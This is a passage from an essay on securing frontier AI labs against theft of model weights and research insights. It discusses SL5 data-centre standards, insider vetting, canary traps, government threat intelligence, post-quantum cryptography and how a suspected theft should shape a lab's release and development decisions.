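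A lab should also have people hunt for intruders without waiting for an alarm, and these hunters shouldn't report to the people who built the defences. Maertens repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure while he ran the service responsible for it. When the navy asked Frowein whether analysis alone could break the machine, he concluded that it could. A lab could similarly ask its hunters to assume that a theft has happened and work out how the thief did it. The hunters need deep access to the lab's systems, which makes them a security risk themselves.

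*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, suggests compulsory holidays and rotating duties as a cheaper check on insiders, because irregularities may surface when the person who usually runs a system is away.

Decoy files can expose an intruder who doesn't know which files are real. A lab could store a useless file that looks like a model's weights and raise an alarm whenever someone opens it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list canary traps, in which each recipient of a document gets a slightly different version. Two possible wordings in each of ten places give 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions, and a leaked copy identifies the person who received it. However, honest employees may waste time on a decoy or act on a false detail.

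In 1943, an accidental canary trap pointed the Americans to a leak when a German message matched one particular Allied dispatch. They could spot the match because they were reading German messages, but an AI lab can't see a foreign intelligence service's files.

The lab also needs a plan for the day it discovers a theft. The plan should specify who can shut systems down, whom to tell, and which records to preserve before repairs begin. It should also specify when to watch an intruder temporarily, as the FBI watched Hanssen, to learn what the intruder has accessed. If the intruder can still reach the weights, the lab should cut off access at once. Customers may also need a warning, because a thief can remove the safety training from a stolen model, as Thiergart points out. Rehearsing the plan takes senior staff's time, and the theft may never happen.

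### The SL5 standard

Some protections take years to build, so a lab that waits for proof of a theft will start too late. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out what reaching SL5 would require. The task force is a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is mainly thinking of a lab that is close to automating AI research, and notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

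The draft requires a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights stay in enclaves, isolated groups of computers that run only tested and signed programs. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which should prevent a theft "even if attempts go undetected". Of the measures, this limit follows most directly from assuming a breach, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the intruder.

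The draft doesn't set the limit. As a rough example, if the weights fill two terabytes, copying them under a cap of 32 kilobytes a second would take two years. An intruder who stayed for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, would get little more than half the file. At four bytes per word fragment, the same cap would allow about 8,000 fragments of output a second, enough to answer about 160 people at once if each received 50 a second. That might be enough for an internal research system, but not for a company serving millions of customers.

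The buildings resemble those where governments handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from escaping. People enter through two interlocking doors and can't bring wireless devices. Computers that process the weights sit in shielded cabinets that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The Great Seal microphone and the bugged typewriters both transmitted by radio, so a building like this would have made them much harder to use. Builders need to plan the shielding from the start, because a lab can't add it to a finished site at short notice.

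The draft also calls for AI chips that receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them only internally. Each chip must block access by the computer it is plugged into, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering. Such chips would address much of Habryka's worry about data-centre staff, but designers have to include these features before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues report that current chips fall short. Memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial makers do not design against physical attack.

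Connections between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. An eavesdropper who had rigged one supplier's devices would then still have to break the other's encryption, unless both relied on the same weakened standard.

The draft sorts staff into five levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and there must always be two of them. They fill out a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's, sit for interviews, and repeat the screening every 13 months. Companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be enough.

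This first draft covers only measures that need an early start, and it doesn't specify how long to keep logs. It also leaves open whether labs could still train one model across several sites, since they would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are credited as contributors, but that doesn't commit either company to implementing any of the measures.

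### Ideas that can leak in conversation

A cap on outgoing data can't protect a secret short enough to say aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to run. Experts at their workshop said some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Techniques for training AI models more efficiently are worth stealing. From 2012 to 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights has a working model immediately, whereas one who steals a technique needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but could then improve every model he trains.

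RAND's report sets out five levels of protection for insights, based mainly on dividing the work into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the fourth level, employees would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report relationships. At the fifth, nobody could work on protected insights remotely, people in the most sensitive compartments could belong to only one compartment, and the lab would provide living quarters on site. The 20 experts RAND consulted agreed on the need for compartments but disagreed about physical measures. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielding and soundproofing essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the money.

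A lab is unlikely to notice this kind of leak, because a conversation at a party leaves no log. Seeing a rival use the same technique wouldn't prove theft, since the rival might have discovered it independently, as the inventors of RSA did with a close relative of Cocks's cipher. The absence of a detected theft is therefore even weaker evidence that a lab's ideas are safe than that its weights are.

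### What only a government can tell a lab

In five of the 17 historical cases, the victim learned the secret from the other side. A lab would depend on its government to discover a theft this way. Victims of less secret intrusions also commonly receive warnings from outside. Brookings' *Voices from the Cyber Past* (2016) mentions more than 3,000 American companies that were told their systems had been hacked.

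In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies gather information on threats to AI systems. The agencies would send labs regular and emergency reports, and key employees would get security clearances faster so that they could read them. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These tests would give a much better estimate of how likely a theft is to be detected than commercial tests do, because the attackers would have some of a top-tier adversary's methods.

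Nevo wants the government to do much more, including helping to build SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and sharing protections against hardware tampering that it has sometimes kept to itself. An NSA essay quoted in Schneier's *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity* suggests a narrower role, in which security agencies do only what government does best or must do alone. Spying on the adversary clearly fits that role. The case for public data centres is weaker, although Nevo doubts that anyone will build them without government support.

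A government that learned of a theft might not warn the lab. The KGB knew about the Berlin Tunnel before the tapping began, and let it run for eleven months to protect George Blake, its source in MI6. An American agency with a source inside Chinese intelligence could face the same choice. If the thief has already finished, a warning can't recover the weights, but it could expose the source. If the thief is still inside the lab, or likely to return for the next model, a warning could prevent another loss. It seems reasonable for the agency to hide how it learned of the theft, but much harder to justify letting a theft continue.

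A warning without evidence may not persuade anyone. The German navy dismissed the correct report from Washington, whose source it couldn't question. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that in December 2026 Matthew Prince of Cloudflare told people to take the NSA's encryption warning seriously but said he couldn't give all the details. Prince could at least tell people what to do. An agency could similarly tell a lab which server to examine, so that the lab's own staff could find the evidence. But the agency might be using the same flaw as the thief against somebody else, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, and then even that hint would give up some of its own advantage.

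A lab therefore shouldn't find the government's silence very reassuring. If an agency learned of 30 percent of thefts and told the victims about half of those, a lab that had put the chance of a theft at 20 percent would lower its estimate only to 17.5 percent after hearing nothing.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message and wait for a way to read it. If he also saves the numbers the two sides exchanged using Williamson's method, he can calculate their key once someone solves the discrete logarithm problem. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Switching to a better cipher protects future messages but not the recordings, as the Soviet Union found with Venona.

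Companies were already replacing vulnerable methods because of the threat from future quantum computers. In March, Google brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029, a year before the usual target (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 made the switch more urgent. After the government's warning on 2 December, eight companies, including Apple and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

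On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they would switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and finish the critical ones sooner. They warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", so others could make similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that nobody has said whether the affected methods are weakened or completely broken. Switching early makes sense in either case, because eavesdroppers can record more with every month of delay.

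Recorded weights lose value quickly. If a model keeps its lead for ten months, weights that a lab sends between data centres in June 2027, just before finishing the switch, will be worth much less by April 2028. Research plans could stay useful for much longer, and so could messages about employees' debts or divorces, which could help a recruiter. A lab should list what it has sent over outside networks and assume that someone may eventually read that material.

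Replacing the cryptography in hardware is harder. Chips and servers check a digital signature before accepting new firmware, the basic software that controls them. The NSA warns that the signature method may be hard to change during a device's lifetime. An attacker who could break the method might forge firmware, much as Flame's developers forged a Microsoft certificate. The SL5 draft relies on signed firmware to protect AI chips, so a lab that buys chips with a vulnerable signature method now could still have the weakness in a secure data centre that opens in 2029.

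### Decisions that depend on having the only copy

Labs sometimes hold back a model, or part of what it can do, because they consider it dangerous. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would initially limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a rival state had a copy, this restriction would still keep those capabilities from criminals, but it would also keep them from most of the organisations the state might attack. A lab that took this possibility seriously would give defenders access earlier and push software makers to fix the flaws its model had found.

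Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding how they found the cryptographic weaknesses and have tightened security around their most capable models. The secrecy depends partly on this security, because someone who stole an unreleased model could use it to look for the same weaknesses.

A lead over competitors gives a lab time to test a new model before releasing it. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and plans to spend four of them on testing, but there is a 15 percent chance that a rival has stolen the model. The rival is then either six months behind or nearly level. The average lead of 5.1 months seems long enough for the testing, but it matches neither case, so the lab needs a plan it could accept in both. Even a rival with a copy might have fewer chips to run it on and less experience of building the next model, in which case the lab would keep part of its lead.

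Deciding how fast to develop AI is harder. A lab that slows down for safety gives a rival time to catch up, especially if the rival can use a stolen model to speed up its own research. But if the rival keeps stealing each new model, faster progress by the lab helps the rival too. A lab that suspects continuing theft therefore has more reason to secure its systems first than to train a more capable model sooner.

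Theft would also complicate an agreement between countries to slow down AI development. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but they couldn't find every copy of the stolen weights or the few chips needed to run them. They would be more likely to notice the much larger number of chips needed to speed up AI research.

### Objections

Supporters of strict security admit that it slows research. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much, and that government clearances took too long. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart proposes designing new security methods for the industry instead of copying the government's.

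Nevo replies that developing the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI, because labs can leave them unused until they need them. That is a good argument for starting on buildings and chips now. It is less convincing about slowdowns later, since a lab that activated SL5 would have to work under its restrictions. Nevo doesn't expect companies in close competition to accept those restrictions on their own. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that high security was costly but necessary against states, and disagreed about when it was worth the cost.

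Defences can help without being perfect. Some people think that no company can keep out a determined state, and Plunkett herself said there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more", but Thiergart argued that labs could at least make attacks much more expensive. Suppose a lab faces ten independent attempts a year. If each has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. If better security cuts the chance for each attempt to 1 percent, the yearly risk falls to just under 10 percent. That is still high for something a lab can't undo, but it is a large improvement.

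Managers who assume a breach may also neglect prevention, because they see little point in guarding something they think is already gone. Dukes, an NSA official, argued against this attitude after intruders stole federal employees' records from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015. The U.S. Air Force quotes him as saying that the government would have been much better prepared if it had spent a tenth of the clean-up money on security at the beginning. The fraction sounds like a rough guess, but prevention is especially valuable for AI labs because they keep producing new models. Even if China already has a lab's current model, the lab can still try to keep China from getting the next one.
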